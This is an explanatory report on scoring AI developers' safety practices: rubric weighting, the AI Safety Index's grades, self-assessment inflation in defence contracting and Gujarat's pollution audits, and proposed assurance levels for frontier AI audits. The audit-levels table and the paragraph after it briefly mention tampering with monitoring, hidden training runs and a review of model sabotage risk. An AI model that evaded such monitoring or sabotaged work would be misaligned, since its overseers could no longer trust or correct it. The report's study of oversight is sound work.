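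Using the weakest practice's score as the total avoids this problem, but then one scorer's mistake on a single mark can decide the total. The rule also becomes useless as a rubric gets longer, because almost every company will score zero on something. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study would get a total of zero, because none commits to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently.

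Ranking developers by their weakest section works better with a few broad sections. On SaferAI's total, which is the average of four sections, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%. But Anthropic's weakest section is 21% and OpenAI's is 28%, so ranking by weakest section would put OpenAI ahead.

Fir's zeros might also reflect missing evidence instead of missing practices. Prabhakar and colleagues allow the lowest score only when a defined search supports the conclusion that something is absent. Otherwise, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable", leaves it out of the average, and reports how much of the rubric received a score. If both of Fir's zeros were marked "not scorable", its mean would be 90, based on 60% of the practices. The 90 alone would mislead readers, so the coverage figure has to appear next to it.

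### Weights and the distance between levels

Fir's lead of 54 to 50 also depends on giving all five practices equal weight. If security and whistleblowing together counted for 45% of the total instead of 40%, Fir's score would fall to 49.5, below Elm's.

No set of weights is neutral, because choosing equal weights is also a judgement about what matters. Prabhakar and colleagues still use equal weights by default, to stop evaluators from adjusting the weights after seeing who benefits. They allow other weights if the evaluator declares them before scoring and also publishes the result with equal weights. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* calls equal weights defensible for a general overview, but recommends that an organisation choosing a platform set weights to suit its own work.

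Small changes in weights can change the order of real rankings too. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings comes largely from risk governance, where it scores 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other three sections shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be ahead.

A less obvious assumption behind a total score is that the levels are equally spaced. The anchors of a graded scale put practices in order, but they don't establish that moving from the second level to the third is as big an improvement as moving from the third to the fourth. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this about their own scale but still average the scores.

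Suppose Elm's and Fir's marks came from SaferAI's scale. We could just as well number its seven levels from 0 to 6 without changing their order. Elm would then have five 3s, Fir would have three 5s and two 0s, and both would average 3. So Fir's lead comes entirely from the choice to make the sixth level worth 90 and the fourth worth 50.

Most readers want a single number, and averaging ordered levels often ranks developers sensibly. A strict statistician might instead report only how many practices reached each level, which avoids assuming how far apart the levels are. If one developer does at least as well as another on every practice and better on some, it will score higher with any positive weights and any spacing of the levels. But if each developer is better at something, the order can depend on the weights and spacing, particularly when their totals are close. A scorer could try several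 sets of weights and spacings and report a tie if the order keeps changing.

### How the AI Safety Index gets from evidence to a grade

The AI Safety Index leaves most of the weighting to its graders. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six categories. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each category they were qualified to assess. They didn't have to grade each indicator, and the Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a category.

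The Institute averages the experts' grades to get a score for each category, then averages the six category scores. The overall scores range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

When experts choose the weights, they can let one company mistake they consider disastrous outweigh several minor successes. A fixed formula can't do this unless its designers anticipated the mistake. But readers can't tell what the expert gave weight to, or recalculate the result with different priorities. The Institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency across the panel.

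The six categories count equally toward the total, although information sharing has 10 indicators and safety frameworks has only 4. Information sharing covers some things that aren't risk practices in the usual sense, such as whether a company completed the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A company that manages risk well but disagrees with that statement could lose some credit.

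The Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the panel agreed. An average of C could come from seven experts who all gave a C, or from four who gave a B and three who gave a D. The divided panel's average might change if one or two members left. Outsiders also can't check for a halo effect. Anthropic leads five of the six categories, which may be because it is better at most things or because experts who like the company grade it generously throughout.

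The top four companies, in order, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their order seems fairly robust to the choice of category weights, because none of them has a better letter grade in any category than a company ranked above it. Further down, the differences in total score are tiny. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud has a better letter for governance and the same letters everywhere else. This can happen because the letters are less precise than the underlying scores.

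### Did OpenAI get worse?

OpenAI's grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, a change marked with a downward arrow on the Institute's scorecard. The table also includes the scores from the Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
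| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI's score dropped by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, but its grade fell from a C+ to a C. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the published grades are consistent with rounding down. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. If the Institute had rounded to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have had a C+ both times, and Anthropic would have had a B- in all three editions.

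A change of graders could easily cause a drop of 0.03. If all seven experts had graded every category, lowering about four of their 42 grades for OpenAI by one step, such as from a B to a B-, would have produced that drop. The panel had eight members in December, according to that month's edition from the Future of Life Institute. By July, two had left and one new expert had joined. The July edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use of AI.

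OpenAI's total was nearly unchanged, but its grade changed in five of the six categories. It fell from B to C+ for risk assessment, from C+ to C for governance and from B to B- for information sharing, but rose from C- to C for current harms and from D to D+ for existential safety. A deployer who cares mainly about how OpenAI tests its models would learn more from the drop in risk assessment than from the overall grade. OpenAI still had the highest risk assessment score of any company in July, because Anthropic's grade also fell from B to C+.

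Other changes in the table are too large to result from rounding. xAI lost 0.52 points and fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta gained 0.22 points and rose from sixth to fourth, partly because only 0.07 points had separated those two places in December.

DeepSeek's scores are harder to interpret because they rose by 0.65 in five months and then fell by 0.55 in the next seven. The company's practices may have changed that much, but the panel may also have had different evidence or applied different standards. The Institute could help readers tell these explanations apart by having each new panel regrade some of the evidence from the previous edition.

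### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Rankings of the same companies can also differ because they measure different things. IBM has the highest score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, with 95 out of 100, but came seventh of sixteen in the White House study, with 53%. The Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, while the White House study scored them on particular promises, including one to secure model weights, for which IBM got no points. The studies also covered different periods, since the White House study stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

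The scores for Meta and Google DeepMind are harder to explain. SaferAI puts Meta just ahead, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind well ahead. In the White House study, Google scored 77% and Meta 67%.

Stelling and colleagues point to SaferAI's narrower scope, which leaves out research and model cards, and to differences between Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Meta's framework describes specific scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and the company scored 41% for this kind of risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies. The framework also makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework more often leaves the company a choice, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

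This is a good explanation for most of the difference, but SaferAI's own result was also very close. Averaging its published section scores puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind by about three-quarters of a percentage point. Meta leads by 1 point in risk identification, 6 in risk analysis and evaluation, and 3 in governance, while Google DeepMind leads by 7 in risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other sections shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead.

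However, scope can't explain the AI Safety Index's grades for safety frameworks. That category covers only published frameworks and uses SaferAI's four sections, yet the Institute's expert panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by July 2026, so the panel may have read better documents than SaferAI did. But in December 2025, the panel's grades were even further apart, at C+ for Google DeepMind and D+ for Meta.

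The experts may have given more weight to risk treatment, where SaferAI also scores Google DeepMind higher. They may have valued the range of risks its framework covers. Stelling and colleagues note that it was the only one of the twelve to include all four types of risk they suggest. Or the experts may have been less bothered by discretionary wording, which lowers scores under SaferAI's rules. The Institute could show which explanation is right by publishing a separate grade for each of the four sections.

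## What goes wrong when developers grade themselves, and what corrects it?

A developer has reasons to score itself too generously, whereas when two outside scorers disagree, either could be the more generous one. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a US defence contractor, scored its own cybersecurity at 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its score was −142. Outsiders have rarely checked AI developers' self-assessments in this way, so the most useful numbers on self-grading come from other industries.

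### Why self-grades drift upward

Vague grade descriptions let developers grade themselves generously without lying. Suppose a rubric gives 75% for outside testing with "adequate time and access", and a developer called Alder gave its contractor three days. Alder's managers remember that the contractor found several problems and that the engineers fixed them, so three days seems adequate to them. An outsider who had seen another developer, Birch, allow six weeks of testing would probably disagree.

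Developers can also choose which evidence to use. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns auditors about "portfolio blindness", or judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. A developer grading itself could easily do the same by describing the tests on its flagship model and leaving out a preview version that it gave to business partners with hardly any testing.

Developers can also have a financial incentive to grade themselves highly, since a good score may help win a customer and a bad one may delay a release. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a deadline. People who work closely together may also stop voicing doubts, even if nobody asks them to.

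Some self-grades are wrong because the company doesn't know the answer. A questionnaire might ask a company what share of its AI systems it has on record. If employees use chatbots that the compliance team has never heard of, the team could answer "all" in good faith.

### How reliable are defence contractors' own scores?

The US Defense Department has contractors score themselves against NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements for protecting sensitive government information. A contractor that has implemented all of them scores 110. It loses points for each one it hasn't implemented, almost three on average, down to a minimum score of −203. The method gives almost no credit for partial implementation, according to slides from DIBCAC (2020), the department's centre for assessing contractors' cybersecurity. So although possible scores span 313 points, the total mostly adds up 110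 yes-or-no answers.

MORSECORP's score of 104 implied that it had implemented nearly all of the 110 requirements. When the consultant rescored it, the company had implemented only 22% of them, or about 24, according to Alston Privacy's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. It didn't correct its score until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant told it the result and three months after the government subpoenaed it. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes the settlement that followed, from which the whistleblower who had brought the case received $851,000.

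The government alleged that MORSECORP knew it wasn't complying with its contracts. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the original 104 came from dishonesty rather than carelessness. But the company learned the consultant's figure in July 2022 and left the old one in place.

One company that got caught doesn't show how common overstatement is. A yearly survey of contractors gives a broader picture, which MeriTalk (2026) reports:

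| Year | Average self-score | Very or extremely confident that their score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | – |
| 2023 | −15 | – |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | 33 | 89% |
| 2026 | 51 | 65% |

The average contractor gave itself a negative score until 2025, so many companies were willing to report bad results. The later rise could reflect better security, more generous scoring or both. Better security alone doesn't easily explain why confidence fell. Contractors may have examined their scores more critically because outside assessments were approaching.

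Among contractors that had undergone an outside assessment, 63% said they passed on the first attempt. The other 37% had presumably thought they were ready, and nearly all of the assessed companies had used outside help to prepare. These figures need some caution because only 67% of the 302 contractors in the 2026 survey had submitted a score, and because CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and so benefits from doubts about self-assessment.

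The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme began with contractors assessing themselves. A second phase would have required many contractors that handle sensitive information to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended that phase in July 2026. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) attributes the decision to government research suggesting that the rules would drive many businesses out of defence work.

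Self-assessments continue during the pause, alongside government evaluations, so for now the department depends heavily on the same kind of score it had been planning to verify. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that by September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in October the task force reviewing the programme outlined short- and medium-term changes.

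### What happens when a company pays its own auditor

An outside audit may be little better than a self-assessment if the company chooses and pays the auditor. This was the system in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the most polluting plants have had to hire auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and submit a report to the state regulator.

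Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
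- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Once plants had auditors who told the truth, their average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs.

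Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other. So the difference can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest auditors. Under the old system, honest auditors risked losing business because a plant could hire somebody more lenient. Plants under that system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

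Gujarat already had several rules that sound like good safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. These rules didn't overcome the effect of letting plants choose and pay their auditors.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes support each other. If only the fee rose, for example, auditors might keep the extra money without doing better audits, and repeat readings would have less effect if an auditor's next job still depended on being lenient.

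More frequent checking alone did not have the same benefit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, also give preliminary results from a related experiment that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because any penalty was still several steps away from the inspection.

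### Do finer scales make overstatement easier?

A finer scale gives self-graders more chances to round up. A developer that deserved 25% on all 65 of SaferAI's criteria could double its total by raising every mark one level, to 50%. No single mark would look outrageous, and it would be hard to prove that the developer had "partially" rather than "moderately" addressed a subject.

Yes-or-no questions lead to fewer errors than graded ones, but each error is larger. A developer that has done half of what a practice requires has to claim all or none of it, and it usually gains more by claiming all. A middle grade at least lets it answer honestly.

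More detailed answers can also be easier to check. The auditors in Gujarat had to report actual readings, and a suspicious number of these fell just below the legal limit. If they had reported only whether each plant met the limit, the regulator would have missed this pattern. A rubric for AI developers could similarly record how many days outside testers had, instead of whether they had at least 20. Developers might have good reasons to choose exactly 20 days, so a cluster there wouldn't prove cheating, but it would suggest which claims to check first.

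MORSECORP's case also supports detailed scoring. Asked only whether it had implemented all 110 requirements, the company would truthfully have answered "no" in both 2021 and 2022, since even a score of 104 isn't perfect. The more detailed score left room to exaggerate, but it also made the exaggeration obvious once somebody recounted.

The recount worked because each requirement was specific enough for the company and its consultant to assess separately. A consultant's overall opinion that the company's security deserved a D instead of an A would have been much less convincing. Neither case directly compared a fine scale with a coarse one, but they suggest that specific criteria matter more than the number of levels. A self-graded scale with five well-defined levels is probably safer than a yes-or-no question about whether testing was "adequate".

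### What self-assessment is good for

Developers know things about their own systems that outsiders would need months to learn, such as which safeguards often fail and which test results surprised the engineers. An honest self-assessment could therefore be more accurate than an outside score.

Self-assessment also costs less than an audit, so a developer can repeat it before every release, but the saving may be smaller than it seems. The US Small Business Administration estimated that CMMC would cost a small business about $388,600 if it could assess itself and $593,800 if it needed an outside assessment. The two estimates cover different groups of businesses, but they suggest that much of the expense comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, whoever does the scoring.

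The most convincing argument for self-assessment is that companies learn from it. MORSECORP could have checked itself against each requirement on the list in 2021 and learned then what its consultant told it in 2022. A company that wants to find its weaknesses gains nothing from inflating its own grade, at least while nobody else sees the result.

### The questionnaire Britain didn't publish

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted to help companies learn in this way. In November 2024, it asked for comments on AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The tool was mainly for small businesses that found existing standards hard to follow. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) explains that each of the tool's ten sections would eventually have a rating, calculated from the company's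 answers, along with advice on what to improve. Completing the self-assessment would not earn a company a certificate.

The draft questionnaire, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)* (2024), mixed two kinds of question. Some were yes-or-no, such as whether the company had an AI policy. Others, such as whether the company had ways to detect unfair results from its AI systems, offered the answers "Yes, for all", "Yes, for some" and "Not for any". A company with 20 AI systems would have answered "Yes, for some" whether it could do this for one of them or for 19.

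Several of the yes-or-no questions were just as vague. One was whether the company responded to concerns "in a timely manner", which the tool described as subjective, suggesting 72 hours as a rule of thumb. Another was whether the company had made all its AI systems and their data safe from third-party interference. It's hard to see how any company could be certain of that, but a "no" would have looked alarming. The questions about how often a company reviewed its records were much clearer, because the options were at least twice a year, once a year and less often.

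DSIT received 65 responses, most of them positive. Respondents liked the structure and thought many of the questions would help companies find gaps. They also found the subjective questions difficult, and a few pointed out that the quality of a review matters more than its frequency. Companies that buy their AI often couldn't answer questions about its training data.

The government had also asked about making its AI suppliers complete the tool and demonstrate a basic standard of management. The overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that this would encourage good practice, but they noted that someone would need to audit the answers. Audits matter because once a contract depends on the answers, a company has a reason to hide the weaknesses that the tool was supposed to help it find.

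In February 2026, the government announced that it would not publish the tool or require suppliers to use it. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of making one questionnaire suit organisations of every size and role, not to the lack of an audit. DSIT now plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. The withdrawal therefore provides little evidence about whether self-assessment works, and the government never had to decide how to audit the answers.

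The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate framework for developers of the most advanced systems to report on themselves. It accompanies a code of conduct for these developers that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed through its Hiroshima process. DSIT expected the OECD's framework and its own tool to complement each other, with the framework making advanced developers more transparent and DSIT's tool giving any organisation a place to start.

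Outsiders can compare a transparency report with a developer's other statements and complain about contradictions, which they can't do with a private questionnaire. But the developer still decides what to write. If Alder reported that "independent experts" had tested its model, readers still wouldn't learn about the contractor's three days.

### Evidence, signatures and spot checks

The simplest remedy is to require evidence with every grade. Alder would have to attach its contract with the tester, the test dates, a description of the tester's access and the tester's report. A developer that has done the work should already have most of these documents, so attaching them takes little extra effort.

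The evidence for a grade should also predate the grade. The Defense Department's method bases a self-assessment on a review of the contractor's written security plan. MORSECORP had no consolidated plan for the three years before 21 January 2021, the day it submitted its score of 104. A reviewer who asked for earlier versions of the plan would have had good reason to look more closely.

A second remedy is to have a named senior person sign the assessment. This should reduce honest ignorance as well as dishonesty, because someone who is personally responsible for an answer is more likely to ask how the team arrived at it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites research from financial auditing in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. This evidence is only suggestive, since the people signing were auditors rather than company executives. Signatures also matter more where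 the law punishes false statements. It is better to have people sign facts than grades, because a factual claim like "our contractor had three days" is easier to prove false than a judgment like "our testing was adequate".

Spot checks are cheaper than checking everything, and they catch habitual exaggeration quite well. Suppose a reviewer gives each claim a 20% chance of a check, the same rate as in Gujarat, and that a check always exposes a false claim. The chance of catching a developer that makes *n* false claims is

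1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance of catching at least one false claim is 20% if there is one, 67% if there are five and 89% if there are ten. Random checks alone are therefore likely to miss a single important lie. A reviewer could check the most serious claims every time, such as those about the security of model weights, and sample the rest.

For graded answers, the checker also needs to allow for honest disagreement. Outside scorers often differ from one another by a level, so a developer that gives itself a B where the checker would give a C may have done nothing wrong. But if the developer's grades are higher than the checker's on nearly every item, the checker could lower all the grades or examine every answer.

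### Four levels of assurance

An independent audit goes further than these remedies because the auditor can look for things the developer didn't mention. But audits vary widely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can justify.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
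|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; favourable results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
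| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | New methods of evasion; hardware that someone compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

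The levels differ mainly in how much auditors have to take on trust. At AAL-1, they rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and compare its release records with its policy. They could confirm that the company followed its rules for a particular release, assuming that it wasn't actively deceiving them.

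AAL-3 auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is for situations, such as arms-control treaties, where auditors must be able to detect even determined cheating. Neither is possible yet. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI (roughly, systems within a year of the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as one of the first AAL-1 audits.

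Audits at higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead people about the developer as a whole. For example, the public version of a model might have excellent safeguards while the servers that store its weights are easy to break into. At AAL-1, an auditor can say very little about risks outside the system under review.

### Printing the assurance level beside the grade

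A disclosure rubric can record these levels in a second column, with an extra entry for claims that nobody outside the company has checked, without changing how it grades practices. Suppose Alder has hired auditors to examine its testing programme, Birch has not, and a third developer, Hazel, has tested thoroughly and had an audit.

| Developer | Grade for outside testing | Assurance | What a reader can conclude |
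|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Red | AAL-2 | The testing was poor, and we can be fairly sure of it |
| Birch | Green | Self-reported | The testing was good if Birch's account is accurate |
| Hazel | Green | AAL-2 | The testing was good, and auditors confirmed the main facts |

Combining the two columns would lose this information. If a rubric gave one point for a green and one for an audit, Alder and Birch would both score 1 out of 2. A reader couldn't tell a practice known to be poor from one that may well be good. Alder might also truthfully advertise itself as "independently audited".

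The Defense Department has used a similar label since before MORSECORP submitted its score. Its *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives every self-assessment a confidence level of "Low", simply because the contractor generated the score. Government assessors can produce a "Medium" score by reviewing documents and discussing them with the contractor, or a "High" score by also watching the security measures in operation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the department posts medium and high scores with the name of the organisation that did the assessment.

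The label shows readers how cautious to be, but it doesn't correct the score. MORSECORP's score of 104 stayed in the government's system for more than two years under a method that rated such scores low-confidence. A label is most useful if it has consequences, such as a rule that a self-reported green rating isn't enough for high-risk uses.

The label should also include a date and the model version. Developers can change a safety filter or give a model a new tool within days of an audit, after which the audit may no longer apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. Under that rule, Hazel's assurance in the table would revert to "self-reported" after a major change, while its grade could stay green until somebody reviewed it.

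### Cost, confidentiality and dependence

The most obvious objection to audits is that they are expensive. A few hundred thousand dollars is a small expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a start-up. Responsible developers may also be at a disadvantage if they pay for audits and others don't. One reply is that the most demanding audits should be only for the companies whose models could do the most harm. Another is that thousands of deployers could rely on the same audit, which would be much cheaper than each investigating the developer separately.

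Funding alone also can't fix a shortage of qualified auditors. Before the Pentagon's pause, Host (2026) reported in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that experts said the programme needed thousands of assessors but had about 100. There are far fewer leading AI developers than defence contractors, so AI auditing could start with a much smaller workforce. But its auditors need rarer skills, and requiring audits before enough people could do them properly would encourage superficial ones. Training academic researchers to do part of the work might help.

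Developers also worry about giving outsiders access to model weights, customer data and details of their security. Other industries have found ways to manage this. For example, companies considering a merger let a small, separate team read sensitive files in a closed environment. AI auditors could similarly work at the developer's offices or on its computers, and the developer could divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. The developer could then publish a summary of the findings, with a statement from the auditors that the summary is fair.

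Technology may eventually reduce how much auditors need to see. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets an evaluator examine a model while protecting both sides' secrets, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use. For now, developers can reasonably cite confidentiality to keep the full report private, but not to refuse an audit.

Dependence on the client seems the hardest of these problems to solve. AI evaluators rely on developers for access and sometimes for funding. A contract can promise payment whatever the auditor finds, but the auditor may still worry about getting the next contract. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Proposed safeguards include disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before someone moves between a developer and its auditor, and limiting how much of an audit firm's income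 can come from one client. In other professions, that limit is usually 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which could be hard to apply in an industry with so few large developers.

Gujarat's experience suggests that rules like these may not be enough while developers choose and pay their auditors. Developers could copy part of Gujarat's more successful system by paying into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire and assign auditors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a few teams may be qualified to test a model for, say, biological risks.

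Checking the auditors would be harder too. In Gujarat, the engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings and the auditors' was hard to excuse. But two honest auditors of an AI developer might disagree about whether its safety team has any real influence over releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving a second auditor the same access so they can repeat some of the work, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

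## How can deployers use graded evidence?

When a deployer is considering a particular model for a particular use, the developer's grades can help it decide whether to buy the model, which uses to allow, what extra tests to run and what to require by contract. There is little public evidence so far that buyers or insurers use published grades in this way.

A low grade is often more useful for deciding what to check than for ruling out a supplier. Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions, and Alder is graded red and Birch green for outside testing. The bank might choose Birch. If Alder's model is much cheaper, the bank could buy it to summarise internal documents, where an employee checks every summary, and test it before letting customers use it. The bank could also ask Alder to give outside testers at least 20 business days with the next version.

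### What is a grade worth?

Suppose a deployer can run its own test of a model for $20,000, and the test would prevent a possible loss of $200,000. The chance of that loss is 30% if the developer's testing deserves an amber rating and 5% if it deserves green. Half of developers deserve amber and half deserve green.

If the deployer knows only that the developer did some testing, the chance of a loss is 17.5%. Skipping its own test would cost it $35,000 on average, so it tests every time and pays $20,000. If it knows the grade, it tests only the amber suppliers, since the expected loss from a green one is just $10,000. Its mean cost is then

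0.5 × $20,000 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $15,000

The grade is therefore worth $5,000 per purchase. A yes-or-no indicator would be worth the same if its pass mark happened to be the cut-off for green.

The grade has to be reliable enough to act on. The deployer should skip its test only if the chance of a loss is below 10%, because the test costs $20,000 and the loss would be $200,000. If scorers give the wrong colour to one supplier in ten, a green-rated supplier has a 7.5% chance of causing the loss, and the grade is worth $2,500. If they get one in five wrong, the chance rises to 10% and the grade is worth nothing.

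The accuracy of people who score AI companies may not be far above that limit. In the White House study, two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their initial marks. If they were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was right about 86% of the time. A grade that accurate would be worth about $1,400 in this example, though the final marks were probably more accurate because the scorers discussed their disagreements.

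Suppliers' self-assessments tend to be too high. If a quarter of the amber suppliers rate themselves green, the chance of a loss among all self-declared green suppliers reaches 10%, and the grade is again worthless. A deployer could test suppliers whose green grade is self-reported and skip the test for those whose green grade an auditor has confirmed.

The value of a grade also depends on how much the deployer could lose.

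| Possible loss | Mean cost without the grade | Mean cost with the grade | Value of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $8,750 (never tests) | $8,750 (never tests) | $0 |
| $200,000 | $20,000 (always tests) | $15,000 (tests ambers) | $5,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 (always tests) | $20,000 (always tests) | $0 |

With these probabilities, the developer's grade affects whether a deployer should test the model only when the potential loss is between about $67,000 and $400,000. A hospital that uses a model to suggest drug doses could lose more than that, so it should test the model whatever the grade. A company that uses one to draft lunch menus has less at stake and probably doesn't need to test it.

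A grade can also lead to more testing. If the deployer's test prevented the loss only half the time, testing every supplier would no longer be worth the money. Without the grade, the deployer would test no suppliers, at a mean cost of $35,000. With the grade, it would test the suppliers graded amber and reduce its mean cost to $30,000.

Real deployers don't know the equivalents of the 30% and the 5%, but they can still make rough guesses and ask whether any grade they might see would change what they do.

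### Which grade should a deployer read?

A category grade is often more useful to a deployer than the overall grade. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gives Meta a D+ overall and Z.ai a D-, but for current harms it gives Meta a D- and Z.ai a C-. A deployer building a chatbot for the public might care more about current harms than about governance and safety frameworks, where Meta's grades are better.

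Existential safety counts for a sixth of the total. eWeek points out that this category assesses work on preventing a loss of control over AI, not the security controls that businesses usually ask about. A company choosing a model to sort invoices may care about existential safety, but the grade won't help it predict how well the model will do that job.

Even a category grade can mix things that matter to a deployer with things that don't. The current harms category has nine indicators, and the panel used it to criticise developers' growing military work, including what it called Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". One deployer might see this as a serious risk to its reputation, while another might want to know only how often the model gives customers harmful advice. Both would have to read the evidence under the individual indicators.

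eWeek considers the index more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products. It recommends that buyers also request current test results, independent tests where available, procedures for incidents, and details of how the developer monitors a model after release. They should ask about major changes to safety commitments too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. An older grade may therefore give credit for a promise that no longer exists.

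### Grades for practices and grades for models

A grade for a developer's practices doesn't measure how its model behaves. Birch's six weeks of outside testing could earn a green even if the testers found that the model often leaks personal data. Alder's model might behave well even though it was tested for only three days.

RiskRubric, a rating system from the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, mostly grades models. Its report cards give letter grades for six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation (Reavis, 2025). According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the testing includes more than 1,000 prompts for reliability and 200 simulated attacks. Each pillar gets a score from 0 to 100, and these scores combine into a grade from A to F. RiskRubric bases its grades on documentation as well as tests.

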